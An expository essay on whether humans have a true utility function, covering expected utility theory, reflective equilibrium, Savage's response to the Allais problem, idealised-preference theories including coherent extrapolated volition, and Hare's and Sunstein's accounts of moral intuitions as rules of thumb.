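# Reflective equilibrium and whether humans have a true utility function

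## What a utility function, an intuition and reflective equilibrium are

Moral philosophers and decision theorists have long asked whether a person's many judgements about what is good or right come from a single underlying scheme of values. Nearly everyone thinks, for example, that it is wrong to break a promise to a friend just because something more amusing has come up. People agree much less about the experience machine, a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The machine would unfailingly give you whatever experiences you like best for the rest of your life, and once inside you would not know that none of it was real. Some people would plug in, some would refuse, and some have no answer.

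Perhaps the same values produce both reactions. If so, people who inquired carefully enough might be able to rank everything that could happen according to those values, and use the ranking to find the right answer about the machine. Or perhaps the judgement about the promise comes from long practice with promises, and the reaction to the machine has no comparable basis. The dispute draws on the idea of a utility function, from decision theory (the study of rational choice), and the idea of reflective equilibrium, from moral philosophy.

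### Utility functions

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, such that a person prefers the option with the higher utility or, when the result is uncertain, the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used "utility" to mean a measure of pleasure or happiness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains. Decision theorists now mostly use it to mean a measure of preference, and those preferences need not be selfish. If you would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinner, the gift has higher utility for you.

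In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto doubted that utility numbers could mean anything beyond an order. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences, but 100, 0 and −8 do so equally well, as the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out. However, an order alone is not enough to guide choices under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60 per cent likely. If a dry walk without an umbrella scores 10, a walk with one scores 5 and a soaking scores 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the scores are 8, 4 and 2 instead, the order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

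Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices between gambles could supply the missing information, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of his idea in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with three holidays. Suppose you like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Someone offers you either Bangkok for certain or a lottery ticket that wins Cardiff and otherwise sends you to Amsterdam, and adjusts the chance of Cardiff until you don't mind which you get. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, the ticket has an expected utility of 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, so Bangkok also has a utility of 3/4. If it happened at a chance of 1/10, Bangkok would have a utility of 0.1, only slightly above Amsterdam's.

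This calculation takes for granted that you rank lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences allow that assumption. They stated four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, you prefer one of them or are indifferent. You never find them impossible to compare.
- Transitivity: if you like B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, you like C at least as much as A.
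- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in your ranking, some mixture of chances of A and C is exactly as good to you as B.
- Independence: if you like B at least as much as A, you still do when someone mixes each of them with the same chance of the same third thing.

Continuity is the least obvious of these. It implies that you would accept a small enough risk of any outcome, however bad, for a modest gain. Many people deny that they would accept any risk of death for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, despite the small risk of being killed.

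The theorem is that a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if the expected values of some utility function rank the lotteries exactly as the person does. It also assumes that a lottery with other lotteries as prizes is worth the same as the simple lottery that gives the same final prizes with the same overall probabilities. Whether a rational person must satisfy the axioms is a separate dispute.

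The function is also unique, except for its zero point and its unit. You could have put Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, which would put Bangkok at 4, with every new number being four times the old one plus one. Temperature scales work the same way. Since 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, it is meaningless to call 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as 10, or one holiday twice as good as another. The size of one gap relative to another is meaningful, so Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on either scale. Comparing the numbers across people requires further assumptions, because two travellers may give identical answers about every lottery while one would love to visit Cardiff and the other dislikes all three cities but dislikes Cardiff least.

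### Three meanings of "our true utility function"

A person's "true utility function" usually means the single utility function that is supposed to capture what they value once errors are removed. But the phrase can mean at least three things, and the theorem supports only one of them.

A true utility function may be no more than an accurate summary of consistent choices. The theorem guarantees that such a summary exists for anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms. Even so, most of the function depends on answers to hypothetical questions, some of them very odd. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who cares about peace in Syria and about being able to play the piano. To find her utilities by von Neumann's method, we would have to know how she ranks peace in Syria against a lottery with a 1/4 chance of peace and a 3/4 chance of piano skills. Nobody will face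 that choice, and if someone did offer it to her, the offer would change what she believes about the world.

The phrase can also refer to a quantity that the brain represents and that drives choice. The theorem does not show that such a quantity exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the claim that a person's preferences can be represented by a utility function from the claim that the person really has the attitudes in the representation, which it calls the Reality Condition. Several philosophers, including Hampton and Zynda, object that the second claim does not follow from the first. The same preferences also fit a description on which the person fails to maximise expected utility and has degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either description. In the textbook's numbered argument for maximising expected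 utility, the claim that the function from the theorem is the agent's true utility function is a separate premise. One can define utility as whatever fits the preferences, but then the utility function is again only a summary of them.

Finally, a person's true utility function may be the one they would have after ideal reflection, with full information, enough time and no inconsistencies. Philosophers call a specified improvement of this kind an idealisation. The theorem doesn't help here either, because it applies only to people whose preferences already satisfy the axioms. An exercise in the textbook, taken from the philosopher John Broome, describes a man called Maurice. He would choose Rome over the mountains because mountains frighten him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because staying in would be cowardly. These preferences run in a circle,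 so no utility function fits them. Maurice can break the circle by reversing any one of the three, and his choice of which to reverse determines whether the mountains, Rome or home comes top. Each resulting ranking is consistent, so consistency can't determine which one is his. If anything can, it is further reflection on his fear, his boredom and his idea of cowardice.

### Intuitions and considered judgements

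In ethics, that reflection usually begins with intuitions. An intuition is a judgement that comes to mind without conscious inference. It may be about a particular case or a general principle, such as that people ought to keep their promises.

John Rawls, the political philosopher who named reflective equilibrium, preferred to start from considered judgements, which a person makes when calm, informed, confident and without a stake in the answer. Considered judgements overlap with intuitions but are not the same, since a person can reach a considered judgement by explicit reasoning, as the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* observes.

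A course handout, *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), questions Rawls's filter. It suggests that people may judge egregious wrongs more accurately when outraged than when calm, and that excluding judgements in which people have a stake biases the process against egoism. If the filter depends on contestable views, then anyone who uses it has already taken a philosophical position before the balancing starts.

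### Reflective equilibrium

The method began outside ethics, before it had a name. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked what justifies our rules of inference. He answered that we justify rules by their fit with the particular inferences we judge to be good, and particular inferences by their fit with the rules. Suppose a roulette player sees red come up five times and concludes that black is due. The inference feels right to him, but he also accepts that past spins don't affect the next one, and this rule accounts for many other inferences he would never give up. So he drops the inference and keeps the rule. If the rule had conflicted with most of the reasoning he trusts, he would have had to drop the rule instead.

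Rawls brought the idea into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), citing Goodman in a footnote. Roughly, a person collects their moral judgements, keeps the considered ones, and looks for principles that would yield them when applied to the facts. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, the person revises one of them, with no rule for which, and continues until no conflict is left. Reflective equilibrium is the final state, in which the person's considered judgements and principles fit together after each has been revised in light of the other.

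Sometimes people keep the principle and revise the judgement. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* considers people who think that rationing medical care by age is just as unacceptable as rationing it by race. Their principle is that treatment must not create inequalities between persons on the basis of irrelevant traits. Then they notice that everybody ages, while nobody changes race. A rule that gives less to the old treats everyone alike when applied over whole lives, but a racial rule never does. They may therefore keep the principle and conclude that rationing by age is sometimes acceptable.

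In other cases, people revise the principle. Suppose someone believes that a society should always adopt the arrangement that produces the most total satisfaction. She then imagines a large majority who would enjoy suppressing a small sect so much that total satisfaction would rise. By her principle, the society should persecute the sect. Rawls counted the injustice of religious intolerance among our firmest convictions, and if she shares his confidence, she will amend or abandon the principle. Rawls considered even such convictions only provisionally fixed, though they are very hard to change in practice.

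Rawls wanted to use reflective equilibrium to justify the original position, an imagined choice in which people select principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. Mikhail (2011), in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function*, finds two accounts of reflective equilibrium in the book. In the first, it helps to show that certain principles of justice are justified. In the second, it helps to describe people's existing sense of justice, much as a grammar describes what a native speaker knows. The difference matters for the search for a true utility function, because a description can be accurate only if the thing it describes exists. Rawls complicated this by holding that the best account of someone's sense of justice is the one that matches her judgements after reflection, which may already have changed them.

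How much a person changes her views depends on what she considers. In narrow reflective equilibrium she looks only at principles that roughly match what she already thinks, and resolves the discrepancies. This might lead one person to a utilitarian outlook and another to a libertarian one. In wide reflective equilibrium she ideally considers every plausible set of principles and all the philosophical arguments for them, and her views may change radically. Norman Daniels, whose 1979 account became the standard one, described the wide version as coherence among considered judgements, principles and background theories, such as theories of personal identity or the role of morality in society. He added that the background theories need some support independent of the judgements behind the principles. For example, if I believe a theory of free will only because it suits my views about poverty,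 the theory gives those views no new support.

Nobody could finish the wide version, and Rawls doubted that anyone can reach the ideal. T. M. Scanlon worried that so broad a method amounts to the truism that we should weigh all the arguments on their merits. Rawls also did not assume that there is exactly one equilibrium. He wrote of seeking "the conception, or plurality of conceptions" that would survive rational consideration, and left open whether careful people would converge.

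### Familiar cases, extreme hypotheticals and five views

In wide equilibrium, the arguments a person has to consider also include thought experiments such as Nozick's experience machine. The machine is an extreme hypothetical, an invented case that goes far beyond familiar ones in the numbers involved, the powers available, the certainty of outcomes or the isolation of one factor. It has a power that no real device has, comes with a guarantee that no seller could honour, and separates experience from everything that normally accompanies it. Familiar cases, such as promises between friends, are the kinds of situation in which a person's intuitions were learned or evolved. A heuristic is a simple rule that usually gives a good answer in the circumstances it suits, and some philosophers and psychologists think that many moral intuitions are heuristics.

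There are five competing views about what lies behind our answers to the two kinds of case. The most ambitious is that every person has a true utility function, which reflection gradually uncovers by removing ignorance and inconsistency. Another is that intuitions are rules of thumb that work well in ordinary life, so a strong reaction to a bizarre case may come only from applying a good rule where it doesn't work. Defenders of thought experiments reply that extreme cases remove distractions, so our reactions to them show what we value. A more sceptical view is that our values are indeterminate far from familiar cases, so there is no fact, even an undiscovered one, about which answer is ours. The fifth view, which comes largely from psychology, is that people often form a preference as they answer, influenced by how the question is worded, instead of consulting a ranking they already had.

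## The view that reflection uncovers a true utility function

People often make mistakes by their own standards. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, give the example of someone who adds 11,866 to 14,977 and gets 26,853. The correct sum is 26,843, and the rules of addition she already follows would show her the mistake. On the most ambitious of the five views, inconsistent preferences are mistakes of this kind, and reflection corrects them. Defenders of the view can cite the decision theorist Leonard Savage, who concluded that he had made such a mistake in his response to Allais's choice problem.

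### The Allais problem

In May 1952 the American statistician Leonard Savage was in Paris for a symposium on risk, where he presented a new set of axioms for expected utility theory. During a lunch break the French economist Maurice Allais, a critic of the theory, asked him to make two hypothetical choices. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, a book that first came out in 1954, gives them in dollars. The first choice is between these two:

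- Gamble 1: $500,000 for certain.
- Gamble 2: a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

The second choice is between these:

- Gamble 3: an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and an 89 per cent chance of nothing.
- Gamble 4: a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 and a 90 per cent chance of nothing.

Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, and both choices are easy to explain. In the first choice, they can have a fortune for certain, and the chance of a bigger one doesn't make up for even a small risk of getting nothing. In the second, they will probably win nothing either way and the chances of winning are almost equal, so they choose the bigger prize.

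However, no utility function yields both choices. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so let winning nothing have a utility of 0 and $500,000 a utility of 1, and let x be the utility of $2,500,000. Gamble 1 then has an expected utility of 1, and Gamble 2 has 0.10x + 0.89. Someone who prefers Gamble 1 must therefore have

1 > 0.10x + 0.89, which means x < 1.1.

Gamble 3 has an expected utility of 0.11, and Gamble 4 has 0.10x. Someone who prefers Gamble 4 must have

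0.10x > 0.11, which means x > 1.1.

No number is both below and above 1.1. The person may be cautious, or extra money may mean little to someone who already has half a million. Either would bring x closer to 1 and explain the choice of Gamble 1, but a person with such a low x should also choose Gamble 3.

Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4. Allais thought such choices counted against the theory. In *A Million for Sure*, Szpiro quotes Allais as writing that people accept the axiom at issue because they haven't seen everything it implies, and that its implications may be quite irrational in some psychological situations. Savage drew the opposite conclusion from his own choices.

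### How Savage corrected himself

Savage imagined that a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets would settle all four gambles. The prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4, so Savage's choice matters only if the ticket is between 1 and 11. For those tickets, the top two rows are identical to the bottom two. Both choices therefore depend on whether he would swap a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He consulted his taste and found he would rather have the certain money. So he still preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, but now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

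If one accepts what Savage called the sure-thing principle, the table shows that the two choices should go together, but not which pair to pick. A bolder person would take the ten chances in eleven and choose Gambles 2 and 4, which is just as consistent. Savage illustrated the principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and also if he knew the Democrat was. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy without waiting for the result. The principle also covers cases where one of the possible events makes no difference, as with tickets 12 to 100, and it plays much the same role as the independence axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

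Savage said that he had corrected an error, although he still felt drawn to his original answers. He recognised that this was odd, since in an important sense a preference can't be mistaken. He gave the example of a man buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio would bring the price to $2,228.41, and the difference looks trifling beside such a large sum. But when the man considers that he certainly wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car, he realises that he was about to make a mistake.

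No one in either story learns a new fact about the goods or the odds, or adopts a new goal. Savage was responding to a difference between the two choices, and he realized that, by a rule he already accepted, the difference did not matter to him. This makes the episode a good model of reflection as discovery.

Other theorists expect people to behave as Savage did. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose experiments did most to discredit expected utility theory as a description of behaviour, wrote in 1979 that people normally correct such anomalies once they notice them. The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa defines behaviour as rational if the person doesn't want to change it after seeing it analysed.

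Savage's change of mind is still weak evidence about people in general, because his first answers contradicted his own theory. He did not claim that everyone would follow him, and he wrote that anyone who kept the common pair of preferences after thorough deliberation would have to abandon or modify the sure-thing principle. He compared this with Daniel Bernoulli, who gave up maximising expected money in favour of maximising expected utility when examples counted against it. Savage was thus using the method of reflective equilibrium before Rawls named it. Experimenters can study whether other people side with the principle, and Mongin (2019) describes a short run of papers from the 1970s in which experimenters asked subjects for the reasons behind their Allais choices.

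A deeper problem is that Savage approved of the answer he gave with the table in front of him but never explained why the table was the better way to look at the gambles. Dietrich and colleagues point out that the original wording invites a comparison between a 90 per cent and an 89 per cent chance of nothing, which seems a tiny difference, while the table invites a comparison between a 1 per cent chance and none, which seems a big one. It is likewise unclear whether the man with the car should think of $93.85 as a large sum for a radio or as a small part of what he is spending that day.

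This matters for the many economists who hold that people have consistent "latent" preferences even though their choices are erratic. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, want public policy to make people better off by their own judgment, and they treat a bad decision as one that a person would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Dietrich and colleagues accept that Savage reasoned coherently but deny that his reasoning supports this programme. The conflict between a person's choices doesn't reveal which one contains the mistake, and an economist has to know that to recover the person's latent preferences.

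Savage himself was not sure whether he was discovering his preferences or changing them. When he noticed that three of them formed a cycle, he would compare them and find that at least one "is not a preference at all, at any rate not any more". The remark begins by describing a discovery, but "not any more" describes a change.

### How a person can be wrong about their own values

Philosophers have extended the idea from gambles to values of every kind. The general form of the view, idealising subjectivism, is that something is valuable in itself for a person if and only if, and because, that person would have a favourable attitude to it after some specified idealisation. The "because" is essential, since someone who thinks that value exists independently of anybody's attitudes could also agree that a perfectly informed person would want what is valuable, on the grounds that such a person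 would recognise its value. An idealising subjectivist thinks that the improved person's attitude makes the thing valuable.

The attraction of the view is that it explains how people can be wrong about what they value without supposing that values are facts out in the world. Consider four people:

- A man is devoted to making his puppy happy. The puppy is really a simple robot that feels nothing.
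- A woman campaigns passionately for a cause. She would lose interest if she realised that she had only been trying to impress a friend.
- A man is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows that the same money could save several lives, but he has never really pictured those lives, and if he did he would give the money away.
- A climber whose hand is stuck under a boulder will die unless he cuts it off. He can't bear to, though he would urge himself to do it if he could step back and think calmly.

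If our values were just whatever we want at the moment, none of these people would be making a mistake. Most of us think that at least some of them are mistaken and would come to agree that they are.

But the four cases are not equally strong. The man with the robot wants a happy animal and has a false belief about how to get one, so his mistake is about means. The man buying the piano, though, may have no false beliefs. Calling him mistaken assumes that what he would want after vividly imagining the lives he could save has more authority than what he wants now. Once an idealisation does more than correct false beliefs, somebody has to decide what else it includes, and philosophers have decided this differently.

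### Versions of the idealisation

The economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian who thought that morality should aim at satisfying people's preferences, but not those that rest on a misunderstanding. His essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), therefore distinguishes manifest preferences, which show in what a person does, from true preferences, which the person would have if they were fully informed, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state to choose. A patient who refuses a safe medicine because she thinks it is poison has a manifest preference against it and, presumably, a true preference for it. Harsanyi later used the terms "actual" and "informed" preferences in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. His version is the closest to a true utility function in the decision theorist's sense, since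 he used von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities to measure how strongly people prefer things. But he thought that morality should exclude even true preferences if they were sadistic, envious or malicious.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed something more like a psychological treatment, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process. Suppose a woman has avoided dogs ever since one bit her as a child. Her aversion is irrational if it would fade once she had dwelt often enough on how rarely dogs bite. The test doesn't depend on other people's opinions about dogs or on deciding beforehand which desires are good. But it also counts as rational any desire that information can't change. An addict's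 craving might well survive a perfect understanding of what the drug does.

Peter Railton, in two 1986 papers, avoided this by changing whose desires count. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, longs for a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed and fully rational version of Lonnie, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, which is clear fluids. This may differ from what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself. A person who knows everything has no use for a guidebook, but he would still want his ignorant counterpart to read one. Similarly, the addict's adviser might still feel the craving but not want the addict to act on it.

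In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value something, in his account, is to desire to desire it, so an addict may desire the drug without valuing it. The ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. To find out whether you value a life of solitude, for example, you would imagine such a life as thoroughly as you can and see whether you want to want it. Lewis's condition gives the imagination a much larger role than Harsanyi's does, and it makes thought experiments the natural way to find out about one's values. Lewis left open whether everyone would react alike.

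Michael Smith made agreement part of the theory. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that a desire can be faulty because it depends on ignorance or error, or because it fits badly with the person's other desires. But two people could correct all such faults and still want different things, and then what is desirable would depend on who was asking. Smith thought this was incompatible with the objectivity we expect of morality. So he added that something is desirable only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were beyond reasoned criticism would converge on wanting it. If they wouldn't converge, nothing is desirable in this sense, so Smith needed a further argument that they would. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), he judged that his 1994 answer to how reason can criticise our basic desires was wrong. He still defends a theory of the same general type, but now tries to derive it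 from what it is to be an agent.

Smith's fully rational people might each have a true utility function even if they disagreed with one another, so the existence of personal utility functions doesn't depend on convergence between people. The other four versions also allow for such disagreement, although Harsanyi would then have to add up the differing preferences.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

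Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, applied the idea to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He wanted to know what people should build an extremely powerful AI to do, assuming they could choose its goal. He didn't want it to carry out orders literally. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew better.

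This case is easy because the Fred who knows where the diamond is hardly differs from the Fred who doesn't. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, he would lose many of his present beliefs along the way, and different possible Freds would probably write different programs. Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how far an extrapolation can go wrong:

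- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree. At a medium distance they would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious. At a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. If Fred would not want a banana after getting one, but would complain if he didn't get one, his volition is muddled.
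- Spread is unpredictability. Fred's volition has spread if the most anyone can say is that there is a 30 per cent chance that he will want a banana tomorrow.

Yudkowsky defines humanity's volition as what we would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. The third condition concerns more than what we know. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, and he classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation.

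Wishes are "coherent" when many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree and are neither muddled nor widely spread on the point. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a clear and strong preference among 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also made it easier for a wish to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That might be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but it is a poor reason to make everyone fill their lives with them. If the whole extrapolation proved too chaotic, the AI should stop rather than guess.

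The proposal therefore doesn't need a complete utility function for each person. It could work if people's extrapolated wishes agreed on a few important matters and were chaotic on all the others. But Yudkowsky also wanted the process to run as we would wish, and a person's wishes about that may be muddled too. Fred, for example, might want both to become kinder and to stay loyal to a family feud.

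### Heuristics in the service of a utility function

A simpler version of the view, found in online discussions of rationality, holds that people begin with some likes, dislikes and social instincts, and that their culture adds other things they value for their own sake. The weights they give to all of these make up their utility function. Nobody can work out the best action from scratch every time, so people also pick up rules of thumb, such as not stealing. When they tell others about their preferences, they are mostly reporting these rules.

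Suppose a man can feed his starving family only by stealing bread. He believes that stealing is wrong and that he must provide for his family, so he seems to contradict himself. Defenders of this view reply that only his rules conflict. His underlying preferences give some weight to other people's property and much more to his children's lives. When he reflects, he revises his rules to fit those preferences, which stay the same. If he still feels torn, they say, he has not yet considered everything relevant to the choice.

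This account explains why people do well in familiar situations and badly in strange ones, and why a change of mind can feel like learning something. A chess player who has always protected her queen, and then gives it up to win a game, has dropped a rule and kept her aim. But everyone knows the aim of chess before the game starts, whereas we have no independent statement of the weights in a person's utility function. Some neuroscientists have looked for a signal of value in the brain.

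One argument for the account is that real preferences can't be inconsistent, because a circular ranking isn't a ranking. That is true of rankings, but it doesn't show that a person has one. The account may also be impossible to refute. If someone thinks for years about the Allais gambles and still chooses 1 and 4, a defender can always say that these are only stated preferences and that more reflection would reveal the real ones. Savage's position was easier to refute and more informative, since he allowed that such a person would have found a fault in the principle.

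### What the view has to establish

All of these versions depend on reflection having an endpoint. Savage reached one quickly because a small table contained everything relevant to his choice. Someone wondering how much to sacrifice for strangers has no such table, and she may go on revising her principles and judgements for as long as she lives. Giving her an imaginary thousand years helps only if her views would settle in that time and a further thousand years wouldn't unsettle them.

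Reflection must also have a single endpoint, at least on the questions the view is supposed to answer. A person who reads the Stoics before she falls in love may settle on different values than she would have if she had fallen in love first, even if she eventually goes through all the same experiences. Broome's traveller is a small example of this difficulty, because he could break his circle of preferences in three places. Critics of ideal advisers have found larger examples.

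Finally, the values we reach through reflection have to be our own. If a novel contained no falsehoods or bad arguments but turned every altruist who read it into an egoist, an altruist who heard about it would probably want to avoid it, but would be glad afterwards if he did read it. Full information would seem to include the novel's contents, and it is not obvious whether the altruist who became an egoist would have discovered his values or lost them. Consistency and agreement can't settle this, because a drug could give everyone the same stable and consistent preferences, and hardly anyone would say that it had uncovered what they valued all along.

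## The view that intuitions are rules of thumb for ordinary cases

Most people learn early not to lie, and learn it so well that lying makes them uncomfortable even when they are sure it is right. Some philosophers and psychologists think that moral intuitions in general are rules of thumb like this one, and that people still feel them in situations where the reason for the rule is missing. Many of them conclude that a good general theory should overrule intuitions about strange cases.

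### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

The British utilitarian R. M. Hare developed this view in the most detail. In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), he imagines returning to West Berlin through the Wall with a young woman hidden in his baggage. Her father has already escaped, and the East German police will treat her brutally if they find her. When the guards ask what is in the trunk, Hare is certain that he ought to lie. He would still feel guilty, and he thinks he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

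In Hare's account, the guilt and the certainty come from different levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles from their upbringing, such as telling the truth and keeping promises, and have strong feelings about breaking them. Nobody could learn principles of unlimited complexity, and no two situations are exactly alike, so a useful principle has to cover many situations that share a few important features. Someone without such principles would be like a driver who must work out from scratch, at every moment, what to do with the wheel and the brake. People under pressure also tend to "cook" their calculations, for example by persuading themselves that a convenient lie will do them a lot of good and hardly hurt anyone.

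At the critical level, people decide which principles to have and what to do when two of them conflict. Hare thinks this requires no moral intuitions, only the facts and the logic of moral words. If I say that I ought to do something, I must say the same about every exactly similar situation, including imaginary ones in which I am one of the other people affected. Hare argues that I could accept only a judgement that does the best, all in all, for everyone. Critical thinking would therefore lead to the same judgements as utilitarianism applied to each act separately.

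Hare imagines an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, who would think only critically. He also imagines a "prole", who cannot think critically and would have to get his principles from others. People are a bit of both. For Hare, the right act is the one the archangel would choose, and our intuitions are a working approximation to that choice.

Hare uses seat belts to explain why fantastic cases don't count against this approximation. Suppose belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 per cent, perhaps because an unbelted driver is sometimes thrown clear of a burning car. A vivid description of the burning car is no reason to stop wearing a belt. Similarly, critics of utilitarianism describe a sheriff who can do the most good by hanging an innocent man and knows that the truth will never come out. Nearly everyone recoils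 from the hanging. Hare replies that they should, because real sheriffs are never in that position and a good upbringing makes people recoil from every such hanging. We would expect this reaction whether or not utilitarianism is right about this sheriff, so it is poor evidence against the theory.

Hare treated slavery the same way. As *Slaves and Citizens* recounts, he invented a land called Juba, where a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for everyone's good. Poor but free people from a neighbouring island try to become slaves there. Hare accepted that it would be right not to abolish slavery in Juba. But he thought that real masters were unlikely to behave so well, and that our horror of slavery is suited to real masters.

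Hare disliked the term "rules of thumb" because a navigator who breaks one feels no guilt, unlike someone who breaks a moral rule. In *Types of Intuition*, published in the London Review of Books, Thomas Nagel recounts how the philosopher Stuart Hampshire could not bring himself to falsely promise a prisoner facing certain death that he would live. Nagel observes that even people who think Hampshire should have lied can feel what stopped him.

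This defence protects utilitarianism from a certain kind of counterexample but gives no positive reason to believe utilitarianism. Hare says that a Kantian could adopt the same two levels, with an archangel who applies the categorical imperative directly to each case. The defence also doesn't show that each of us has a true utility function. Hare's archangel considers the preferences of everyone affected, which requires those preferences to be definite enough to consider.

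### Rules detached from their purposes

The psychologist Jonathan Baron looked for the effects of such rules in people's decisions. In *Nonconsequentialist decisions* (1994), he reports that people prefer harmful omissions to less harmful acts, favour the status quo over alternatives they would otherwise judge to be better, and ignore deterrence when deciding on punishments. In an experiment with Ilana Ritov, people set a penalty for a company whose vaccine or birth control pill had harmed someone. In one version, a higher penalty would make companies try harder to produce safe products. In the other, it would make the company stop production and leave only less safe products on the market. Most people, including a group of judges, chose the same penalty in both versions.

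Baron suggests that people overgeneralise rules that produce the best results in a limited set of cases, and become committed to the rules regardless of their purpose. A pupil makes a similar mistake when he learns to find the area of a rectangle by multiplying two adjacent sides, then does the same with a slanted parallelogram because he doesn't know why the rule works for rectangles.

In 2005 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this idea to law and public policy. One of his moral heuristics is to punish betrayals of trust and never reward them. The rule usually makes sense, because a family robbed by its babysitter loses money, as it would to any thief, but may also find it hard to trust a babysitter again. Sunstein thinks the rule misfires when people apply it to safety equipment. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars at the same price. Drivers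 of the first had a 2 per cent chance of dying in a serious accident, while drivers of the second had a 1 per cent chance, plus a 0.01 per cent chance that the airbag would kill them. More than two thirds chose the first car, accepting almost double the risk of death. People who chose between plain risks of 2 per cent and 1.01 per cent preferred the smaller one, so those who chose the first car had not misread the numbers.

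Another of Sunstein's heuristics is never to cause a death knowingly. This is an excellent rule in ordinary life, where only a monster would carry on with a game knowing that it would kill a spectator. But people also tend to apply it to a car company that rejects a $100 million safety improvement that would save four lives, because its limit is $10 million per life. They punish such a company more severely than one that took a similar risk without a cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein also imagines two companies with ten million customers each. One knows that its product will kill ten of them, and the other knows that its product carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, so the expected number of deaths is ten in both cases. Sunstein predicted that people would punish the first company more, though he had no data on this pair. He pointed out that governments also know that new highways will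 kill people, and few of us think that they should stop building them.

### What counts as a moral error

Psychologists who study judgements of probability can use the rules of probability to show that people have made a mistake. In a famous experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people read about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judged that she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Ethics has no agreed standard of this kind, so a critic can say that Sunstein's examples show only that people disagree with him.

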